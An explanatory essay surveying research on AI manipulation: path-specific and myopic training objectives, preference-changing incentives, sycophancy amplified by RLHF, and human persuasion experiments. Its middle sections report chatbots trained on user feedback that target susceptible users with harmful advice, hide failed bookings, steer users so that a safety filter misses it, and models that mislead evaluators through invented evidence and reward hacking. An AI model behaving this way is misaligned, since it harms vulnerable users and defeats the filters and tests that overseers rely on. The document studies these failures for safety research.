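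Running this test on a real system requires knowing what is true, what the target believes, and what the system would do if the target's response were fixed in advance. Testers can infer belief from behaviour by counting a client as believing that the risky fund is better if she acts as she would after seeing proof of it. This avoids having to ask her, but it can't distinguish a client who believes the adviser from one who gave in because she was tired of arguing.

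The news app could pass any test for deception, because the stories it uses to make the user angry may all be true and she may draw no false conclusion from them. A test for intent to change her mood would still flag the app.

### Changed compared with what?

Measuring how much the app has influenced its users requires an estimate of how they would have been without it. Suppose nobody is angry at the start of the two days and half the users are angry by the end. If the baseline is their initial state, the app has made 50% of its users angry. But the news was bad that week, and 20% of similar people without the app became angry too. If the baseline is that natural change, the app's share is 30 percentage points. The designer could also specify a third baseline. If the designer forecasts that 60% would have become angry anyway, the app appears to have calmed people down.

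The choice of baseline can also change what a system learns to do, if training scores the second day by the user's baseline mood instead of her actual one. It would make no difference in the original example, because the second day's payoff depends only on her mood and any baseline would add the same amount to both choices. It can matter if an outrage post also starts a comment thread, and the 1.5 comes only from an angry user who returns to that thread. If *p* is the baseline probability that she is angry on the second day, outrage then scores 0.8 + 1.5*p* + 1.0(1 − *p*) = 1.8 + 0.5*p*. Informing scores 2.0 whatever her mood, because it leaves no thread to return to.

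| Baseline | Users angry anyway | Measured influence | Score for outrage | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | 0% | +50 points | 1.8 | Inform |
| Natural change without the app | 20% | +30 points | 1.9 | Inform |
| Designer's forecast | 60% | −10 points | 2.1 | Outrage |

The system switches to outrage once the baseline passes 40%, so a careless or self-serving forecast could bring the behaviour back while the company truthfully reports that it has corrected for influence.

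*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) compares similar options for the baseline. Freezing the initial state works if the designer can record it and expects little change. A rule for how people usually change works if the designer knows the usual pattern. Farquhar et al. consider it most principled to pick a trustworthy default policy and simulate how people would have changed under it, but this requires a good simulation. In every case, the baseline must not depend on the system's own actions. If the company estimated natural change from users whom its app had already made angry, the correction would have no effect, because *p* would approach 1 and the score for outrage would return to 2.3.

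### Path-specific objectives

This way of scoring is a *path-specific objective*. The designer marks some variables as *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to say what their values should be and that deliberately influencing them can easily do harm. Training then counts only the effects of an action that reach the reward without passing through the delicate variables. In the original two-day example, this objective scores the second day as though the system had not changed the user. Outrage then earns 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8 and informing earns 2.0, so the system no longer has an incentive to anger her.

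The advantage of this approach over penalising anger is that nobody has to decide how angry a user should be. A penalty would give the system a reason to keep the user calm about things that ought to make her angry.

Everitt and colleagues had proposed a special case for recommender systems. They would reward a system for the clicks that a separate model of the user's original preferences predicts, rather than the clicks it actually gets. The prediction has to leave out the effect of earlier posts, for instance by estimating how often people would click on each post if they saw it alone.

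Farquhar and colleagues first tested their method in a toy world where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent does this and collects 10. When the method marks the person's position as delicate and freezes it, the agent takes the long path and collects 1. If this agent acts at random one time in ten, it sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident and then takes the short path. The method removes the incentive to push someone in, but doesn't stop the agent benefiting once the person is in the river.

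Their second test simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users became more interested in whatever they were shown. They marked users' preferences as delicate, but not users' loyalty to the platform, because they thought a service could fairly earn loyalty by being good. All three baselines slowed the drift in preferences, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. But preferences still drifted, and even completely random recommendations caused some drift. An accurate recommender shows people more of what they already like, which strengthens those preferences even when the recommender has no incentive to change them.

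The same thing can happen in the news app. If outrage scored 1.1 on the first day, its path-specific score would be 2.1, and the app would post it and make the user angry as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is safe only when the delicate variable is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many directions, but they also give the counterexample of a user who happens to be most interested in content that would radicalise her. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, a system that showed her this content would not intend to radicalise her, but under Ashton's it might obliquely intend to, if it could foresee that she was almost certain to be radicalised.

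The designer also has to choose which variables to protect. An app that protects mood but not beliefs still has an incentive to mislead people. One that protects everything about the user gets no credit for teaching her anything that matters later. Farquhar and colleagues call this choice a complicated ethical decision. It also depends on being able to represent mood, belief and loyalty as separate nodes. Experiments alone can't establish path-specific effects over several steps, so the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions. Beliefs are also hard to observe.

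Better models of people might help in testing for manipulation. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends these diagrams to decision-makers who have limited memory and don't form beliefs rationally. The framework so far covers only one decision-maker at a time, but a model of manipulation needs at least two.

### Planning one step at a time

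*Myopic optimisation* is a simpler method in which the designer trains the system to maximise the immediate reward at each step and ignore later rewards. On the first day, the reward is 1.0 for informing and 0.8 for outrage, so the app informs. The method needs no diagram, list of delicate variables or estimate of how the user would otherwise have changed. It should help because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, a recommender can't get someone addicted in a single step.

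A myopic system also ignores good long-term effects. Suppose a careful guide to the week's news earns a reward of 0.7 on the first day, and the user values it enough to come back, which brings a reward of 1.6 on the second. A path-specific objective that protects only her mood still counts the full 2.3. A myopic system never writes the guide, because it compares only the first-day rewards, 0.7 for the guide and 1.0 for the alternative.

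A 2025 design, *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval* (MONA), is meant to recover some of this loss. An overseer judges how promising each step looks for the future, and the system receives that judgement as part of its immediate reward. An overseer who thinks the guide will build loyalty might add 0.5, raising the guide's reward to 1.2 and making it the best choice. The system gets no reward for what happens on the second day, so it can't learn by trial and error that angry users come back. But it will also miss any good plan whose value the overseer doesn't recognise.

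Neither version helps when manipulation is rewarded immediately. If outrage gave a reward of 1.1 on the first day, a myopic app would choose it too. Including approval in the reward also adds a path to the diagram, from what the system writes, through the overseer's opinion of it, to the reward. The system then has an instrumental control incentive on that opinion, and it can act on that incentive in a single step.

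## How training on human feedback rewards influence

Human approval is also the main training signal in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a standard way to turn a language model into a chatbot. People compare or rate the model's answers, a second model (the *reward model*) learns to predict their ratings, and training adjusts the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes what the developer wants (such as a correct answer), what a person with a few minutes to check will approve, and what the reward model predicts that person will approve. Training responds only to the predicted approval, which a chatbot can raise by giving better answers or by changing what people believe, feel or want so that they rate it more highly.

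### Preferences that the system can change

Most training methods treat a person's preferences as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. They start from the usual model of a decision problem, in which a system in some state *s* takes an action *a*, reaches a new state and collects a reward. To this they add the person's *cognitive state*, θ, which covers anything that affects how she rates the system, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The system's action now affects both parts of what comes next, with probability

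P(next *s*, next θ | *s*, θ, *a*),

so the system can change the standard by which the person judges it.

In the paper's main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates the conspiracy theories at −100, but seeing them makes him a believer, and he then rates them at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, showing him conspiracy theories for *H* steps scores −100 + 100(*H* − 1), which is −100 for one step, 0 for two and +100 for three. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Bob would originally want the system never to show him this material, but once converted he would want it always to do so. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, and the paper calls such a case *normatively ambiguous*.

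We can't tell from the numbers which Bob is right. They could be the same if the system were instead coaxing a reluctant beginner into a sport he came to love, and many people would approve of that. A designer could treat θ as one more fact about the world and write a single reward function that depends on it but, as Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out, would still have to decide whose rating counts when an action changes the person's preferences.

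### Whose ratings count?

A client keeps an investment adviser for two years. She starts out cautious, but a year in anything riskier than the safe fund makes her bold from then on. She would rate a year in each investment as follows:

| Investment | Rating when cautious | Rating when bold |
|---|---|---|
| Safe fund | 6 | 2 |
| Mixture | 4 | 5 |
| Risky fund | 0 | 10 |

There are nine possible two-year plans. Three of them come out best, each under a different standard:

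| Plan | Judged by her initial preferences | Judged by her preferences each year | Judged by her final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, then safe | **12** | 12 | 12 |
| Mixture, then risky | 4 | **14** | 15 |
| Risky, then risky | 0 | 10 | **20** |

If the adviser goes by her initial preferences, it should leave her in the safe fund. If it goes by the preferences she has at the time, it should change them gradually by putting her in the mixture first, since she loses only 2 points in that year and then gains 10 from the risky fund. If it goes by her final preferences, it should put her straight into the risky fund. She would hate the first year, but she would give it 10 when she looked back on it after becoming bold.

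Real training methods resemble these standards, though only under simplifying assumptions. A recommender system that counts clicks as they come in is using people's current preferences. Standard RLHF for chatbots is closer to using final preferences, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it has already had its effect on them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight possible objectives:

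| Objective | What the system maximises | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Ratings by the preferences held at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Ratings of every step by the last preferences | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Ratings of every step by the first preferences | Can lock those preferences in |
| Natural shifts reward | Ratings by the preferences people would have had without the system | Gives up on improving on that natural change, and can still permit bad influence |
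| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time ratings, with preferences required to develop as they would have without the system | Often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The next rating only | Misses later harm and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | Ratings by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose that set |
| ParetoUD | The best plan that no reachable set of preferences rates below inaction | Often allows only inaction |

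Training on initial preferences gives the system no incentive to change the standard used to judge it, but can still reward influence. If Bob is already a believer when training records his preferences, the system will keep him one, and will convert him again if he changes his mind. The system can also change a person as a side effect of giving him what he first wanted. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he loses 10 points a step by the preferences he then has.

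The natural-shifts objective is similar to the path-specific objectives used to counter incentives to change someone's mood. Both depend on an estimate of how people would have changed anyway.

ParetoUD, where "UD" stands for *unambiguously desirable*, is the paper's own proposal for allowing some influence without deciding which preferences are right. Suppose that without the adviser the client would buy the safe fund both years, which is worth 12 to her if she is cautious and 4 if she is bold. The mixture followed by the risky fund is worth 4 and 15, so ParetoUD rules it out because the cautious client would be worse off. If the adviser finds the same safe fund at a lower fee, raising its yearly ratings to 7 and 3, the totals become 14 and 6. Both versions of the client gain, so the adviser may go ahead. But an adviser limited to such improvements could never help her get over an excessive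 fear of investing if her cautious self objected. This seriously restricts tutors and therapy chatbots, whose purpose is to change people.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues conclude that every objective on the list either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be much use. Their small, invented examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. The examples also assume that the designer knows everyone's ratings and how they would change. Carroll and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because the conflict remains even with perfect information. They are right about the conflict, but many everyday requests may involve no change of preferences worth worrying about. They don't think the problem makes useful assistants impossible, since people manage to help one another without a settled theory of whose preferences count.

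Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. The paper proves a theorem for cases with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the average long-run rating is higher after the change than it could be without it, a system that maximises real-time ratings will cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. The client's ratings average 6 a year in the safe fund while she is cautious and 10 a year in the risky fund once she is bold. Even if her first year in the risky fund were rated −100, making her bold would produce a higher total over 28 years than leaving her cautious. But short horizons reward clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the reader's trust later. The paper reports that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

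### Agreement

A chatbot can raise its rating in a single reply by agreeing with its user, without changing her preferences. Researchers call this *sycophancy* when the chatbot favours agreement over accuracy. According to *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), a 2023 paper by Sharma and colleagues, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that raters preferred sycophantic answers to correct ones at significant rates. The same source summarises Shapira and colleagues' explanation that if agreement and high reward already tend to go together in the original model's answers, the reward model learns to reward agreement, and training makes the chatbot more agreeable.

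A small bias in the reward can have a large effect. RLHF commonly includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If training fully optimizes this objective, it multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(*r*/β), where *r* is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the original model agrees with a mistaken user 40% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement one point higher than correction. With β = 1, the odds of agreement rise from 0.4/0.6 to (0.4/0.6) × e ≈ 1.8, a probability of about 64%. With β = 0.5, the probability is about 83%.

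*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that no amount of preference data can fix this, because a choice between two answers can't convey everything that the rater values. More ratings also won't help if the raters share the bias. But a developer can change how training uses the ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a version of training that prevents agreement with the user's stance from increasing, but otherwise produces a chatbot as close as possible to the one ordinary training would have produced. In the example above, the chatbot would endorse 40% of mistakes instead of 83%. It wouldn't endorse fewer than 40%, because the correction doesn't remove the sycophancy that the original model already had. The paper also says that researchers often can't tell whether the increase comes from the learned reward, the optimisation method or a combination of the two.

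### Finding the susceptible users

More harmful behaviour can emerge when users themselves supply the ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as a thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as a thumbs down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these, had it hold new conversations, and repeated the cycle. The conversations had about 128,000 different starting points across four settings.

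In the setting modelled on therapy, the chatbot learned to encourage users who wanted support for a harmful habit. When users were unsure about a risky activity, it learned to leave out the drawbacks. In political conversations, it learned to agree with extreme views. When a booking failed and the user couldn't see the error, it learned to claim success or to talk the user out of the trip. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, and larger models, up to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, also learned them.

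At first, every simulated user rewarded this behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore reduced the share of susceptible users in that setting to 2%. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character, encouraged their harmful habits, and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

An example with invented ratings shows why this raises the average rating. Susceptible users, who make up 2% of all users, rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 5, while everyone else rates them 2 and 8. Honest advice for everyone averages 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 8 = 7.94, and encouragement for everyone averages 2.14. Encouraging only the susceptible users and giving everyone else honest advice averages 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 8 = 8.02. A company that watched its average rating would see it rise by 0.08 and would have no reason to suspect that the chatbot was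 harming one user in fifty.

The chatbot learned to target gullible users without being told who they were. In one variant, the groups differed only in whether they liked red or blue, and it learned to target the right group even faster. In another, the opening messages were identical, so it had to work out the difference during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users. However, half the users in these variants were susceptible. When the chatbot is unsure about a user, guessing that they are susceptible is riskier if only 2% of users are, so the variants don't establish that weak clues would be enough at that rate.

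### What the filters and tests missed

Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the behaviour. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but in the therapy and political settings the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead. The filter missed much of this steering, even though it had access to the failed booking and its instructions specifically described hiding errors as deception.

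Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity also often showed little change, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, they showed no difference from the original model. The extra safety examples made the benchmarks more misleading, because they improved the scores without removing the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. Using another model to check the chatbot's replies worked better when the harm was obvious, but it required conversations like those used in training, which outside testers usually don't have.

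The researchers gave the chatbot a private space to reason before it replied. There it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes while openly considering how to deceive them. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", but caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. The chatbot also behaved differently with near-identical users, which is firmer evidence that it was responding to susceptibility, but a learned association between a type of user and a type of reply could produce that difference without any planning.

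### Approval and accuracy

Wen and colleagues used human evaluators to test whether RLHF makes a model more convincing without making it more accurate. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes each to judge whether the choice was right. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a model's program worked, and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators earned more when they judged correctly, and didn't know whether the output came from a model before or after RLHF.

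| Task | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely improved. With the reward model built for the task, evaluators did worse than chance. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers, invented more convincing evidence for them, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests people tried. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness itself, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests the reward was the cause.

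The story results now look much weaker. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the code and found that the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the model received fewer than 500 of them during training. They estimate that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. Few developers would deliberately train a model on questions it couldn't answer. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The original researchers replied that limited information is part of any realistic human check, but their paper hadn't mentioned these restrictions.

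Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but supplied the full stories and used a newer model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed at about 50%. They blame the missing text for all of the earlier *reward hacking* (rising reward with falling accuracy), but their own comparison doesn't quite support this. When they removed the text again, the newer model's accuracy stayed close to chance but the reward hacking didn't return, so something else they had changed must also have mattered. They repeated only one of the three cases and didn't rerun the human study. The programming result is less in doubt, though the training setup also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

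### Do simulated users exaggerate the effect?

Williams and colleagues accept that parts of their set-up are unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and users who took up a risky activity always had a good experience at first. A language model playing a susceptible user may also reward bad advice more reliably than a real person, who might be suspicious or not rate the reply. The measured rates of harmful behaviour therefore aren't estimates of how often real products behave this way.

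The main defence of the simulated-user study is the 2% result, since the argument needs only a few people who reward harmful replies. That result answers the objection that most users aren't so easily led, but real ratings from so small a group might not be frequent and consistent enough to train on. The researchers also cited Wen and colleagues' human study as support, though the re-examination has since weakened that defence. Micah Carroll worked on both the re-examination and the simulated-user study.

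Some evidence suggests that small groups of real users could affect how a model behaves. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) notes that developers repeatedly retrain many models on new batches of user feedback, and reports that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can make a model spread false information. However, those users were trying to corrupt the model, while the susceptible users in the simulation were just rating replies they liked.

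Developers may also come to use simulated users in commercial training. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, describe growing evidence that optimising language models with simulated users "holds substantial promise". If developers do this, a chatbot could learn to exploit the simulator's weaknesses and then try the same tactics on real people, whether or not those tactics work on them.

The 2024 experiments used old models, so they are better evidence of what this training can produce than of how current chatbots behave. The risk has since appeared outside the laboratory. *LLM Hypnosis* cites a 2025 disclosure by OpenAI about sycophancy in the context of learning from user feedback. Chandna and colleagues, who criticise the story experiment, also accept that production systems have learned to mislead people because they were optimised for user feedback. They consider this importantly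 different from training on paid raters. A chatbot usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters have in common. It often has a good deal of information about its user, especially if it has access to their earlier conversations.

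## Experiments on people's beliefs and choices

Researchers use randomised experiments, similar to medical trials, to measure how far a chatbot changes what people believe or do. These experiments require real participants, although simulated users can reveal which behaviour training rewards.

### How an influence experiment works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the fund adviser can talk people into choosing the risky fund. She recruits volunteers, describes both funds, and asks each volunteer how they would divide $1,000 between them. A computer randomly assigns the volunteers to two groups. The first group discusses the funds with the adviser, which is instructed to promote the risky one. The second, the control group, does something else, such as reading a leaflet. Everyone divides the $1,000 again, and the researcher offers them a choice involving real money, such as staking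 a small bonus on the funds they picked. Finally, she debriefs them by explaining what the adviser was instructed to do and correcting anything false it told them.

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average before the conversation. If volunteers chose their own group, those who talked to the adviser might already like risk. The researcher also needs a control group because people's answers change anyway. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) asked 1,035 people to rate a belief from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a chatbot. The ratings moved by an average of almost 16 points in either direction. But among people whose chatbot had no hidden aim, the rises and falls nearly cancelled out, leaving a net change of 1.4 points. The costly choice helps check sincerity, since a volunteer might move a slider to please the researcher but is less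 likely to give up money for that reason.

### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments of this kind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They tested Gemini 3 Pro in three domains:

- **Public policy.** Volunteers rated their support for a policy. They could then sign a petition and give up part of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a campaign group.
- **Finance.** Volunteers divided a hypothetical $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a $1 bonus on their chosen mix, having heard that it might double, stay the same or halve.
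- **Health.** Volunteers chose between two food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects. They could then ask to see a health adviser and give up part of a bonus for a trial supply.

The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictional. The debriefing included a video and a compulsory quiz to make sure nobody left thinking they were real.

About a third of the volunteers talked to a model under *explicit steering*, meaning its instructions gave it a covert goal and told it to use particular manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a model under *non-explicit steering*, meaning it had the covert goal but was told not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The rest read information cards that were also one-sided, so the experiment compared persuasive conversation with persuasive reading, not with balanced advice or no information.

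Akbulut and colleagues recorded two kinds of belief change. If a volunteer started neutral or on the model's side, her belief counted as *strengthened* if she moved at least halfway from her first answer to the end of the scale. If she started on the other side, her belief counted as *flipped* if she crossed the midpoint.

They report the results as *odds ratios*. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. If five out of ten people who talk to an adviser change their minds, the odds are 5/5 = 1. If two out of ten people who read a leaflet change theirs, the odds are 2/8 = 0.25. The odds ratio is 1/0.25 = 4, although the first group was only two and a half times as likely to change their minds. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means the leaflet worked better.

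In the table, bold marks the ratios whose 95% confidence interval excludes 1, which means that chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

| Outcome | Steering | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | Explicit | **1.46** | **4.76** | 1.04 |
| | Non-explicit | **1.39** | **3.53** | **0.73** |
| Belief flipped | Explicit | **2.10** | **3.44** | **1.42** |
| | Non-explicit | **1.83** | **3.05** | 0.79 |
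| Signed a petition or asked for an adviser | Explicit | **1.34** | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| | Non-explicit | **1.25** | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Gave up or staked money | Explicit | 1.25 | **1.52** | 1.16 |
| | Non-explicit | 1.25 | **1.38** | 1.02 |

The model changed beliefs more than it changed behaviour. In public policy, 40% of volunteers under explicit steering signed the petition, compared with 34% of those who read the cards. The difference in donations, 15% against 12%, could easily be due to chance.

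In finance, 62% of participants staked their bonus under explicit steering, compared with 52% of those who read cards. But Akbulut and colleagues count anyone who staked the bonus, whatever mix of investments they had chosen, including a participant who rejected the model's advice and confidently backed her own choice. The result may therefore show that talking about investments makes people more willing to invest, whether or not they follow the model's advice.

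### What the cards did to the results

The most surprising result is in health, where people who talked to the non-explicitly steered model were *less* likely to strengthen their belief than people who read the cards. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the research, notes that the AI was least effective on health topics. The underlying percentages suggest a different reading, at least for strengthened beliefs:

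| Share whose belief strengthened | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly steered model | 56% | 49% | 59% |
| Information cards | 47% | 17% | 58% |
| Odds ratio | 1.46 | 4.76 | 1.04 |

In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the model strengthened beliefs least often in finance. Its odds ratio relative to the cards was still by far the highest there, because the finance cards rarely strengthened beliefs. In health, the cards did almost as well as the model, so the ratio was close to 1. With better finance cards, the same conversations would have looked much less dangerous.

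The cards don't explain everything, because the model did do best in finance on one measure. Under explicit steering, 65% of the finance volunteers who started on the other side switched sides, compared with 55% in health and 49% in public policy. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the health cards, presented as reviews from a focus group, may have been unusually convincing. They also suggest that safety training made the model stick closely to its instructions on health, where volunteers found it more repetitive and less helpful.

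Akbulut and colleagues found some difference between India, the UK and the US on every outcome in every domain. Volunteers in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US often didn't differ from each other. In health and public policy, Indian volunteers were more likely to give money even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. The researchers conclude that developers should test for manipulation wherever they plan to release a system.

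That advice is sensible, but these tests support it only weakly. The results for each country combined people who talked to the model with people who only read cards. Indian volunteers may be more willing to give money in a study whether or not they talk to an AI. Showing that the AI influenced people more in one country than in another would require comparing the difference between the conversation and card groups in each country.

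### Manipulative tactics and their success

For the public policy conversations only, Akbulut and colleagues also counted how often the model used eight manipulative tactics, which they call cues. These were appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, creating doubt about other people or institutions, creating doubt about the volunteer's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. The model used at least one cue in 30.3% of its responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering, which gave it a covert goal and an instruction not to deceive.

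Another language model did the counting. It agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples but with human raters on only 57% of a set chosen to include borderline ones. Experts and laypeople also disagreed with each other about the borderline responses. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is large enough to be believable, but the exact percentages depend on how the judging model classifies borderline responses.

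More than tripling the rate of cues made no detectable difference to any of the four public policy outcomes. Explicit steering produced more belief change on one measure in finance and both measures in health, but nobody counted the cues in those conversations.

People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where the model maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other sources. No individual cue was significantly associated with behaviour. These results don't show that fear is ineffective, because the model selected when to use it. If it used fear mainly with volunteers who were already resisting, fear would look ineffective even if it had persuaded a few who would otherwise have held out. An experiment that assigned the tactics at random could settle this.

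Shen and colleagues also found little relation between manipulative tactics and success in changing beliefs. They took nine automated ratings from earlier research, most of them designed to detect deception or manipulation in text, and applied them to their own conversations. Eight had no significant correlation with how much people's beliefs changed, and the ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. Language models did better when asked directly to predict a person's final rating from the transcript. Their predicted changes had a correlation of 0.38 to 0.46 with the real ones, though they were typically wrong by 14 to 17 points. The transcripts therefore contain some evidence of how much a person's beliefs will change, but counting manipulative phrases mostly fails to detect it.

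### Advisers with a hidden aim

An AI adviser may not need special tactics to do harm. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour and colleagues gave AI advisers hidden objectives in financial and emotional decisions. According to Shen and colleagues' summary, people shifted towards the harmful options, and a hidden objective alone was nearly as effective as a set of explicit psychological strategies. Akbulut and colleagues' public policy results also suggest this.

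Shen and colleagues' own experiment used everyday requests for advice about careers, money, privacy, health and relationships. Each person exchanged at least five messages with GPT-4o. In some conversations the model had a hidden harmful aim, such as getting the person to spend more or depend on it emotionally. In others the hidden aim was benign, such as pointing out cheaper options or encouraging the person to seek support offline. In the rest it had no hidden aim. In some conversations the model also received a profile of the person, including their personality and values.

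The first version of the paper gives these average changes, in points towards the adviser's aim:

| Hidden aim | Without a profile | With a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +9.7 | +10.4 |
| Benign | −2.8 | −0.4 |

With no hidden aim, the average was 1.4. Comparing against an ordinary chatbot removes the effect of simply talking the question over, and by that comparison a harmful hidden aim made a difference of 8 to 9 points. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because the paper gives a combined average of 5.8 for the four groups in the table, but it should be about 4.2 if the groups were equal in size.

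The profile added less than a point to the effect of a harmful aim. This doesn't rule out the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues saw in their simulations, because GPT-4o was given only a description and an instruction, with no training on users' feedback.

The table also does not show that harmful aims are inherently more persuasive than benign ones. Shen and colleagues explain the difference by noting that many people already agree that they should rest more or protect their privacy, so a benign adviser has little left to change. A fairer comparison would test harmful and benign aims on beliefs that start equally far from what the adviser wants.

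It is also unclear whether these changes are harmful. For example, people rated the statement that AI can provide emotional support. Someone who agrees with it more strongly after a conversation may be becoming unhealthily dependent or may have learned something true, and the rating doesn't show which.

### Persuasion by volume

The largest effects come from research on persuasion in general. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. Three were about British political issues. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about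 a neutral topic.

The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved people by about 13 points more than the neutral chat did. The human persuaders did less well:

- ordinary online workers managed 4.7 points
- professional canvassers managed 6.9
- the best online workers from a four-round persuasion tournament managed 7.2
- elite debaters, including four world champions, managed 8.3.

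The debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research, and they could win up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they reached 9.7, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

These figures can't be compared with Akbulut and colleagues' odds ratios to decide which AI is more manipulative. A neutral chat contains no arguments about the policy, so the 13 points include the effect of everything people learned from the persuasive conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues had also told the models to persuade by providing information. If good evidence changes a person's mind, that is rational persuasion. For the same reason, Akbulut and colleagues call their measure *persuasive* efficacy, even though they study manipulation.

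The AI systems' advantage seems to come from information. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to a similar length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. This is only a correlation, and the limit changed both length and speed, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. According to Akbulut and colleagues, an earlier study by Hackenburg and others, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), found that factual richness mattered more than personalisation or model size.

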